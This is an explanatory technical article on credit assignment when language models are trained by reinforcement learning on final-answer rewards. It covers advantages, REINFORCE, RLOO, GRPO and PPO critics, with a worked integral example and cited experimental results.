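# Credit assignment from sparse outcome rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

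## What is the credit assignment problem when only the final answer is scored?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it to teach their models to reason. They give the model a problem with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics question, and the model writes a response, which consists of its reasoning and a final answer. A program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, and returns a single number called the outcome reward, usually 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

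Credit assignment is the job of working out how much each decision in a response contributed to the outcome. A long response contains many decisions, and they seldom matter equally. In a math solution, one line may hold the key idea, a dozen others may only restate it, and a dropped minus sign near the end can make the answer wrong. *InT* (2026) describes a response as a sequence of self-contained steps that may contribute unequally, while the training signal depends entirely on whether the final answer is correct. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a paper from Meta, objects that current methods spread the one reward uniformly over all tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and so ignore which steps led to success or failure. It is less clear how much this harms performance. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points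 out that methods that treat all tokens alike often perform well, which is hard to reconcile with the classical view that accurate credit is critical when rewards come late.

The problem is much older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described it for programs that play chess or checkers, where a vast number of internal decisions lead to a single win or loss. Minsky thought that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions receives a millionth, would work only in special cases where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another. He also quoted Allen Newell's doubt that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Minsky favoured local rewards for subgoals and a training sequence of gradually harder problems, both of which have counterparts in current work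 on language models.

Later work concentrated on sequences of decisions made over time. Sutton's 1984 doctoral dissertation was titled *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), he contrasted assigning credit from the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome with assigning it from the difference between successive predictions. The field still has no agreed mathematical definition of credit. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect half a dozen paraphrases of Minsky's question and find that they agree only informally. Work on language models mostly uses one measure of credit, the advantage, which has an exact definition.

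The number of decisions that share one reward depends on the problem. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. In the tests of *Formula-One Prompting* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 6,742 tokens on one set of olympiad problems and 17,578 on another. Newer models can write much more. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports averages on very hard problems ranging from 22,200 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80,300 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.6 Sol Max at 37,100. These figures come from different problem sets, so they do not establish a trend. They are also test-time lengths, and responses in published training runs can be shorter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, cut their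 mathematical training responses off at 8,192 tokens, which still leaves one bit of feedback to cover thousands of choices.

### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions, rewards, and a rule for moving from one state to the next. The usual set-up for a language model that writes a single response, which Kazemnejad et al. and Wang et al. both use, is as follows.

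The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the part of the response written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, which assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to every possible next token. Appending the chosen token to the prefix gives the next state. The reward is 0 at every token except the last, where the checker returns the outcome reward $R$. There is no discounting, the common practice of shrinking rewards that arrive late, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 50,000.

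Appending the same token to the same prefix always gives the same new prefix, so state transitions are deterministic and all the randomness in the outcome comes from the model's sampling of tokens. Determinism also lets an experimenter return to any point in a response by feeding the prefix in again and sampling a different continuation, which few other reinforcement-learning settings allow. However, Zhang notes that feeding the text in again does not restore the model's exact internal state, which adds some noise, and the set-up fails altogether for agents that browse the web or run tools, because what comes next then also depends on the outside world.

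### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The value $V(s_t)$ of a prefix is the average reward the current model would get if it continued from there. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the continuation ends in a correct answer, as Wang and colleagues explain. The value depends on the model as well as the text, so the same half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.1 under a weak one.

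The advantage of a token is the difference it makes to this probability. In general reinforcement learning one writes it as $A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the average reward after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Since appending a token leads to exactly one new prefix, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is just the value of that prefix. If one also sets the value of a finished response equal to its reward, a single formula covers every token:

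$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage is the value after the token minus the value before it.

Training uses these numbers as weights. The policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest, is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over responses that the current model samples, $T$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more probable after prefix $s_t$. A token with a positive advantage pushes the parameters towards writing it again, one with a negative advantage pushes them away, and one with an advantage of zero contributes nothing. (In practice many teams add a penalty for drifting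 too far from the starting model, which leaves the argument unchanged.)

The trouble is that the training program does not know the true advantages. It has the reward $R$, and the simplest stand-in for the advantage is $R - b$, where $b$ is a reference score, the baseline. Subtracting a baseline does no harm on average, provided that $b$ depends only on the prefix and not on the token chosen next. For a fixed prefix,

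$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1. Whatever constant multiplies this sum, the result is still zero, so a baseline changes the noise in the update and leaves its average alone. The value $V(s_t)$ is a natural choice. Once the prefix and the next token are fixed, $R$ averages out to $V(s_{t+1})$, and hence $R - V(s_t)$ averages out to the true advantage.

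Papers use "advantage" both for the true difference in values and for whatever estimate a training method uses in its place. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the "advantage" is the reward of a response relative to those of other responses to the same prompt, and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

### The advantages along a response add up

Write out the advantages of all tokens in a response and add them:

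$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0) = R - V(s_0).$$

In the sum of a response's true advantages, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves the reward minus the value of the bare prompt, which is how much better or worse the response did than the model usually does on that problem. The true advantages divide this fixed total among the tokens. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, a success leaves only 0.05 to divide, compared with 0.99 on a problem that it solves 1% of the time.

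The same cancellation applies to any stretch of text. The advantage of a line of a derivation, treated as a single step, is the value after the line minus the value before it, which equals the sum of its tokens' advantages.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove the identity for deterministic environments in general and show what changes when the environment is random. In their lottery example, two people pick numbers and one wins, but the choice of numbers deserves no credit because the draw decided the result. When chance events outside the agent's control affect the outcome, the sum needs a second set of terms for them. They call the two parts skill and luck. A single written response has no luck term, because even when the model fails by drawing an improbable wrong token, that draw counts as its own action.

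A small example makes the bookkeeping concrete. A model solves an integral in three steps.

- Step 1 is routine: the model rewrites the problem in a standard form and always gets this right.
- In step 2 it chooses a substitution. It picks the right one half the time, and after a wrong one it never recovers.
- In step 3 it carries out the computation. After the right substitution, it does so correctly 80% of the time.

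The value of the prompt is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. It is still 0.4 after the routine rewriting. After the choice of substitution it is 0.8 or 0, and after the computation it is 1 or 0. Taking differences gives the true advantages:

| What happens | How often | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right substitution, correct computation | 40% | 1 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
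| Right substitution, slip in the computation | 10% | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Wrong substitution | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The advantages sum to the correct totals, $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$ for the success and $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$ for each kind of failure. At each step, they also average to zero over the model's choices. For the computation after a right substitution, the average is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$.

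Both kinds of failure earn the same reward, so a method that uses only the reward of one response cannot tell them apart, even though the right substitution has an advantage of +0.4 whether or not a later mistake spoils the answer. In the last row, step 3 follows a wrong substitution and has an advantage of zero even if the model computes correctly, because an advantage measures a step's effect on the chance of success and nothing the model does at that step can change the result. These numbers depend on the model as well as the text. If the model learned to compute flawlessly, the prompt's value would rise to 0.5, the right substitution's advantage would rise to +0.5, and step 3's advantage would drop to zero.

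We can also trace the uncertainty about the outcome to its sources. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the summing identity as a case of a standard result about martingales (running totals whose next change always averages zero) and derives a corresponding split of the variance into a part from the actions and a part from the environment. When the task is to write text, only the part from the actions remains. In the example, the variance of the reward is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, of which the choice of substitution contributes 0.16, the computation 0.08 and the routine first step nothing.

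Real responses seem to be similarly uneven. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the value before and after each step on a sample of competition problems and found that most steps had little or no advantage. In their example response, a single step is critical, and the model always finishes correctly from there on. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a response correctly derives $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then claims that $x = 0$ is the only solution, which lowers the estimated chance of success by 0.992. In another response, a correct counting step raises it by 0.430. All these figures are estimated from sampled continuations, so they carry some sampling error, but a drop of 0.992 leaves little doubt about which step caused the failure.

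### Dense credit and dense reward

A sparse reward arrives once, at the end of a response, while dense rewards arrive at many points along it. A method that assigns a separate number to each step does not necessarily make the reward dense.

Dense credit spreads the information in the outcome over the steps. The advantages in the table are dense in this sense, even though they come only from checking the final answer. Someone who knew no calculus could fill in the whole table by having the model finish the solution many times from each point and counting the correct answers. With a success rate of 40%, one outcome carries 0.97 bits of information (a fair coin toss carries one bit). In the example, this divides into 0.61 bits about the substitution, 0.36 about the computation and none about the routine first step. Better credit assignment can divide the 0.97 bits among the steps more accurately,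 but it cannot get more information from the same response.

Dense reward adds information about the steps. A teacher who reads the response and marks the substitution as wrong provides information that the outcome alone did not contain, and does so after a single attempt. A process reward model, a learned model that scores intermediate steps, can do the same. However, dense reward may also change the target of training. If the teacher gives a point for every correct line, a neat computation after a wrong substitution earns a point even though its true advantage is zero, which encourages the model to produce correct lines that don't help it reach the answer. True advantages avoid this risk because they only divide up the existing reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise say their method aims "to optimize a given reward, instead of designing new ones".

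The literature does not always distinguish between assigning credit from the outcome and adding new information. Zhang's survey sorts 69 papers into 56 core methods, which change how a signal derived from the outcome reaches individual actions, and 13 that supply a related signal or assist in some other way. But it also counts process reward models as credit assignment methods. This is partly justified because a process reward model's scores can come from human graders or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. If they come only from these outcomes, the model is closer to a value estimate than to a new source of information, even though its output looks the same as that of a model trained on human grades.

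A dense reward does not in itself make credit assignment easier, as Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) show with an example in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding the same positive constant to a sparse reward at every step makes it dense, but doesn't change the best behaviour or make it easier to work out which actions mattered. The example requires episodes of equal length. In text generation, where the model controls the length of its response, a constant bonus per token would reward padding. A bonus for getting closer to the goal is also dense, and it does help, because it depends on what the agent did. They propose measuring difficulty by "information sparsity", which is how little the untrained system's actions reveal about the rewards that follow.

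Credit assignment is also distinct from exploration, the search for a first success. If the model in the example never found the right substitution, every prefix value and every advantage would be 0, and there would be no credit to assign even with a perfect method of dense credit. A teacher's mark on step 2 would still provide information, though.

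## How can one score for a whole response teach a model about its steps?

The simplest way to train on a score that arrives at the end is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each response, the training program shifts the parameters to make that response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. Although the program doesn't identify which steps were good, over many responses the update favours good steps over bad ones. The integral example is small enough to check this by hand.

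Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, starts the derivation from an obstacle. The reward comes from an outside program, so nobody can differentiate it with respect to the model's parameters, which affect only how probable each response is. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$ over all possible responses, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

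$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The second equality holds because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. So the same number $R(y)$ multiplies every token's term. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action, which leads to the same update.

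Feng also notes that, in general reinforcement learning, this formula credits an action even for rewards that arrived before it. The usual remedy is to count only rewards that come after the action. That doesn't help here, because the only reward comes after the last token.

### From a group of scores to a weight on every token

With a reward of 1 or 0, plain REINFORCE gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, so a failed response has no effect on the update. Subtracting a baseline from the reward lets failures affect the update too. Of the baselines Ahmadian and colleagues describe, a moving average of all rewards so far in training takes the least compute, but it works poorly when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the model solves one problem 95% of the time. Nearly every response to that problem then gets a weight of +0.5 for doing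 what the model already does. The mean squared weight is 0.25, about five times its value with a baseline of 0.95.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO; Kool et al., 2019) and GRPO (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024) sample several responses to each prompt to obtain a baseline for that prompt. Neither method needs a critic (a second network that predicts values).

In a sample of ten responses to the integral that matches the model's odds exactly, four succeed, five choose the wrong substitution, and one chooses the right substitution but makes a computation error. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other nine from each response's reward. For a successful response, three of the other nine also succeeded, so its weight is $1 - 3/9 = 0.67$. A failure gets $0 - 4/9 = -0.44$. GRPO subtracts the mean of all ten, 0.4, then divides by their standard deviation, 0.49.

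| Responses | Reward | RLOO weight | Reward minus group mean | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes | 1 | +0.67 | +0.6 | +1.22 |
| 6 failures | 0 | −0.44 | −0.4 | −0.82 |

RLOO leaves a response out of its own baseline for a technical reason. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the baseline is then independent of the response it applies to, which keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, but this does little harm. For a group of $G$ responses with mean reward $\bar R$,

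$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right),$$

so subtracting the full mean shrinks every RLOO weight by the same factor, 0.9 for a group of ten. A slightly smaller learning rate would have the same effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at a success rate of 50%, as *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) also notes. Without the division, responses to very easy and very hard problems therefore get small weights on average. The division gives all problems the same typical weight by doubling the update on a problem that the model solves half the time and multiplying it by about ten on one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time.

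For a single prompt with a 0/1 reward, this rescaling leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The standard deviation depends only on how many responses succeeded. On average, then, every success gets one fixed weight and every failure another, which amounts to the original reward multiplied by a constant and shifted by a constant. Across prompts, though, the target does change. With large groups, GRPO climbs the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, and this function is steepest near 0 and 1. It is debatable whether the extra emphasis helps. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* relies on the hypothesis that prompts with higher reward variance are more informative, and selects training problems accordingly, which favours those of middling difficulty. (If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every weight is zero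 under both methods.)

The last operation is to apply the weight to the text. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives the formula for RLOO, which adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in the response, both reasoning and answer, and multiplies the sum by the response's single advantage. RLOO treats this advantage as a constant when differentiating. GRPO does the same, but its original form also divides by the length of each response, which introduces a bias.

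The true advantages of the tokens in a successful response add up to +0.6, but GRPO, before normalisation, gives the full +0.6 to every token, and a response may have thousands of them.

### Why uniform credit is right on average

This apparent excess credit does no systematic harm, because a useless token appears in failures as well as successes. The table below uses the same ten responses and shows the average weight of each step over the responses that contain it, before division by the standard deviation.

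| Step | Weights it receives | Average | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine rewriting | four of +0.6, six of −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Right substitution | four of +0.6, one of −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong substitution | five of −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct computation after the right substitution | four of +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Slip after the right substitution | one of −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Any computation after the wrong substitution | five of −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

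The averages equal the true advantages for the first two steps of the solution. For the computation, they are off by the same amount for every option the model had at that point. After the right substitution, the averages for the correct computation and the slip are both 0.4 too high, and after the wrong substitution, the average for every computation is 0.4 too low.

These shared errors cancel in the update. Suppose a single parameter controls the odds of a correct computation after the right substitution, currently 80%. Raising it changes the log-probability of a correct computation at a rate of 0.2 and that of a slip at −0.8. The total update to this parameter is $4 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 + (-0.4) \times (-0.8) = 0.8$ with uniform credit and $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 + (-0.8) \times (-0.8) = 0.8$ with the true advantages.

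The general argument takes two lines. Fix a prefix $s_t$ and a next token $a_t$, and average the weight over all the ways in which the response could continue:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - b \mid s_t, a_t\big] = V(s_{t+1}) - b = A(s_t, a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - b\big].$$

The average weight is the true advantage plus a bracketed term that is the same for every possible next token. That term contributes nothing to the average update, by the same identity that lets a baseline be subtracted without biasing the gradient. It appears because, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out, the RLOO baseline estimates only the value of the initial state, which is the prompt alone. The term gets larger as the value of the prefix moves further from the value of the prompt.

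The average update is exactly the policy gradient only if the current model sampled the responses, because the cancellation requires each token to appear as often as that model would choose it. Responses from an older version have the wrong token frequencies. The baseline must also be independent of the response it applies to, apart from harmless constant factors such as the 0.9 above.

The remaining condition is that no clipping takes place. GRPO inherits clipping from PPO, an earlier algorithm. Clipping stops updates from pushing a token's probability further from its value at sampling once it has moved too far. This removes some tokens' contributions and keeps others, so the cancellation is no longer exact. With a single update per batch, the probabilities have not yet moved, so nothing is clipped. Even with several updates, clipping may seldom matter. Ahmadian and colleagues found that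 it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that turning it off made no meaningful difference, though they trained on human preferences rather than mathematics.

The condition on sampling routinely fails in large training systems, where responses may be several updates old by the time the system trains on them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the update with a group-mean baseline without assuming any particular distribution of training data. This derivation gives another justification for using the method on old responses, but it doesn't restore the equality with true advantages.

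### The price is noise

Uniform credit gives the routine rewriting step in each response a weight of +0.6 or −0.4, although the step's true advantage is zero. If all ten responses word the step identically, these weights cancel within the group, but in practice the wording varies. Suppose five responses begin the step with one phrase and five with another, and the choice doesn't affect the answer. If three of the four successes contain the first phrase, that phrase gets an average weight of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. When the four successes are scattered at random over the ten responses, a split at least this uneven occurs 52% of the time, and the model then learns a small preference for one phrase by chance.

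Averaging over more responses reduces the random error, but slowly, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses. A step that affects the outcome as strongly as the substitution stands out after a handful of responses, but one that raises the chance of success by one percentage point must appear about 2,400 times before its average push is as large as the random error in that average.

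Longer responses make this worse because they contain more irrelevant choices. Suppose the solution also includes 1,000 two-way choices of wording that don't affect the answer, each made by a coin toss with its own parameter. The program must average over 1,500 responses before the combined random pushes on these choices shrink to the size of the useful push on the substitution. (Per response, the useful push has a squared size of 0.04, and each coin toss adds a variance of 0.06.) The true advantages would give all 1,000 choices a weight of zero. With separate parameters, the random pushes would not affect the substitution, but in a neural network all choices share parameters, so noise in one place can disturb what the model does in another.

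The calculation also suggests why training on long responses is possible. When a model is nearly certain of its next token, the gradient of that token's log-probability is close to zero, so the weight on it hardly matters. If each of the 1,000 choices were 99% certain instead of a coin toss, the 1,500 responses would drop to about 60. Ahmadian and colleagues argue similarly that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position, despite its large vocabulary. They attribute earlier reports that REINFORCE fails on language to experiments that started from random or weak models.

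To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data with four settings that trade noise against bias. The reward rose steadily as bias decreased and noise increased, and was highest at the unbiased setting. This supports their view for chat replies scored by a reward model, but the experiment does not cover the much harder case of a 30,000-token derivation with one bit of feedback.

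Larger groups reduce noise by giving a more accurate baseline and more responses to average over. The first benefit shrinks quickly. Compared with using the prompt's exact value as the baseline, leave-one-out raises the variance of the weights by 100% with two responses per prompt, 14% with eight and 7% with 16. Beyond that, extra responses help mainly through averaging, and adding more prompts to the batch has much the same effect. A test on programming problems in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) fits this pattern, though it didn't cover very small or very large groups. GRPO ended at 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% accuracy with 8, 12 and 16 responses per prompt.

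Increasing the group size doesn't remove the basic problem. Even with a perfect estimate of the prompt's value, 0.4, the routine step in each response still gets a weight of +0.6 or −0.4. To give the step a weight of zero, the program would need to know the value just before and just after it.

### GRPO as a hidden process reward model

Under some conditions, GRPO does contain estimates of this kind. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML), Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a process reward model that nobody has to build. Sullivan (2025) is an earlier, single-author version with the same title.

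A group of responses to the same prompt forms a tree with the prompt as its root, because some responses begin with the same tokens and diverge later. Each stretch of tokens that several responses share counts as one step. The step's reward is the mean outcome reward of the responses that pass through it. This mean is a Monte Carlo value estimate (the share of correct answers among sampled continuations). The step's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation.

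The theorem is that replacing GRPO's uniform weights with these step advantages leaves the loss exactly the same. The proof rests on the fact that responses with the same prefix and the same next token also have the same gradient at that token. Let $\lambda$ be the set of responses that share a stretch, $|\lambda|$ their number, $A_i$ the GRPO weight of response $i$ and $\hat{A}(\lambda)$ the step advantage. Then

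$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = |\lambda|\, \hat{A}(\lambda)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In the integral example, suppose the five responses with the right substitution are identical, token for token, up to the end of that step. Their pushes on those shared tokens, four of +0.6 and one of −0.4, add up to the same total as five pushes of +0.4. This holds exactly in every group, whereas the earlier argument was about an average over many groups.

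Sullivan assumes that the loss weights all tokens in the group equally, as in a common variant of GRPO. Dividing each response's loss by its length would make the same token count more in a short response than in a long one. Sullivan also assumes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The equivalence is trivial unless some responses share an opening, because otherwise each response is a single step and its step reward is just the outcome reward.

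To see how often openings overlap, Sullivan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematical problems with a limit of 4,096 new tokens. Only 12 of 6,700 groups had no partial overlap with six responses per prompt, and none of 1,100 did with 36. As accuracy on held-out problems levelled off, the trees grew deeper and the shared stretches covered more of each response.

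Sullivan sees a flaw in the factor $|\lambda|$, which multiplies the update to a step by the number of responses that contain it. When the advantage is positive, this amplifies the increase in a shared step's probability, which leaves less room to explore alternatives. When the advantage is negative, it can make part of a good response much less likely. In the paper's example, three of six responses share an opening. Those three earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the others earn 0.5 each. The shared opening has a mean of 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so its advantage is −0.22, and GRPO triples the decrease in the probability of the best response's opening. The proposed correction, $\lambda$-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share it.

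This is probably not a flaw in the estimate. The policy gradient is an average over the model's own choices, so a step that the model takes more often should count more often. Without that weighting, the constants in the table above no longer cancel. Suppose that after a good opening the model takes route A nine times and route B once, and both are equally likely to lead to a correct answer. On average, GRPO does not change their odds. $\lambda$-GRPO counts the two routes equally and so pushes the model towards the rarer one, B. After a bad opening it does the opposite and strengthens the more common route. This may well be useful, since the model keeps trying alternatives after promising openings, but the benefit would then come from changing the training target, not from estimating the same target better.

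The measured effect is positive but uncertain. Sullivan compared both methods on two small models, with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, using groups of six and 1,000 training steps. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | none | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
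| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | none | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

$\lambda$-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. In all four trials, it also reached a higher peak on the validation problems, by more than 10% on average, in less than half the training steps and with almost no extra computation. But the largest gain in the table is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than it started, and the Qwen scores on one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, have margins of error of about nine percentage points. Sullivan acknowledges the small models and the single training set as limitations.

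A group counts toward the overlap figures if two of its responses share an opening that the others lack, even if that opening is a single token. The 99.8% therefore means that some overlap almost always exists, but the overlap may end before the decisive steps. If two responses that have agreed so far choose the same next token 99% of the time, they share about 100 tokens on average before they diverge, or 1% of a 10,000-token response. Larger groups help only a little, since the closest match among 35 other responses would share roughly the first 400 tokens of a given response.

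Long overlaps between responses arise where the model is nearly certain what to write next, so the gradient there is close to zero whatever the weight. The step rewards matter mostly where responses branch, and in a small group they are estimated from very few outcomes. If two of six responses take a branch, its estimated value can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

After the last branch, a response shares its prefix with no other response, so the theorem gives all its remaining tokens the same weight, as in the ordinary description of GRPO. The construction also treats two responses that choose the same substitution in different words as unrelated, because it compares tokens and not meanings. Any averaging over such pairs has to come from the network's shared parameters, since an update that makes one wording of an idea more or less likely can do the same to another.

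## What does a learned critic add, and why did many teams drop it?

A group of responses yields value estimates only for the prefixes that several of them share. To get an estimate at every token, one can train a second network, the critic, to predict the value of any prefix. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO; Schulman et al., 2017) trains a critic alongside the policy, the model that writes the responses.

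The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. Training reduces the squared error $(\hat V(s_t) - R)^2$ at every token, where $\hat V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction and $R$ is the outcome reward. Every prefix of a correct response therefore has a target of 1, and every prefix of an incorrect one has a target of 0. These targets are crude but right on average. If 40% of the responses that pass through a prefix end correctly, a prediction of 0.4 minimises the squared error. In long responses, though, nearly every prefix occurs only once, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes. The correct prediction for a prefix also changes during training, because every update changes the policy.

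### How PPO turns predictions into advantages

PPO computes its weights by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), an earlier method from Schulman and colleagues. GAE adds up the predicted changes in value from the current token to the end of the response, and shrinks each change by a factor $\lambda$ (lambda), between 0 and 1, for every token of distance:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \big[\hat V(s_{t+l+1}) - \hat V(s_{t+l})\big], \qquad \hat V(s_T) = R.$$

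The last change in the sum runs from the critic's final prediction to the actual outcome. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first change remains, which is the advantage with predictions in place of true values. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the reward minus the predicted value.

With $\lambda = 0$, the accuracy of the weights depends on the critic. An error in $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ can differ from one possible token to the next, so it can push the policy in a wrong direction no matter how many responses the program averages over. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's prediction depends only on the prefix and acts as a baseline, so even a poor critic leaves the average update correct. However, the weights then include noise from everything the model happens to write after the token.

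The integral example shows how much a critic could help at best, if it predicted every value exactly. The table gives the mean squared weight on each step, treating a step as one action.

| Weight | Routine rewriting | Substitution | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the prompt's value (0.4) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Perfect critic, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Perfect critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

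At $\lambda = 1$, a perfect critic gives the first two steps the same advantages as an exact baseline for the prompt, because the value is still 0.4 when the model takes them. The critic helps only after the value has changed. Removing the noise on the routine step requires a smaller $\lambda$, which in turn requires a critic accurate enough to trust.

### The reward that never arrives

A common default is $\lambda = 0.95$. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this value comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and their sum is noisy. A language model gets one reward at the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, and one 1,000 places earlier with a weight of about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The training signal for these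 early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from comparing the critic's current prediction with a weighted average of its later ones, which are about 20 tokens ahead on average.

This decay would do no harm if the critic were accurate, because its next few predictions would fall after a bad step. If the critic is inaccurate, the outcome does almost nothing to correct the weights on early tokens. The decay can also make the critic less accurate. Many implementations train it towards $\hat V(s_t) + \hat A_t$ instead of $R$, so when $\lambda$ is below 1, the targets for early prefixes consist almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions.

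Yuan and colleagues found a second problem with how teams often initialise the critic. They start from a reward model, which has learned to score complete responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rise over the course of a response, whatever the text contains. Each rise counts as a gain in value, so early tokens, which have the most rises ahead of them, get the largest undeserved advantages. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell too.

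Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two fixes to PPO. It first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy until the critic's predictions are reasonable. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a separate, smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The tests used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a context of 8,000 tokens.

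| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$ throughout | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.9$ | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.95$ | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.99$ | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 1$ | 29.4% |

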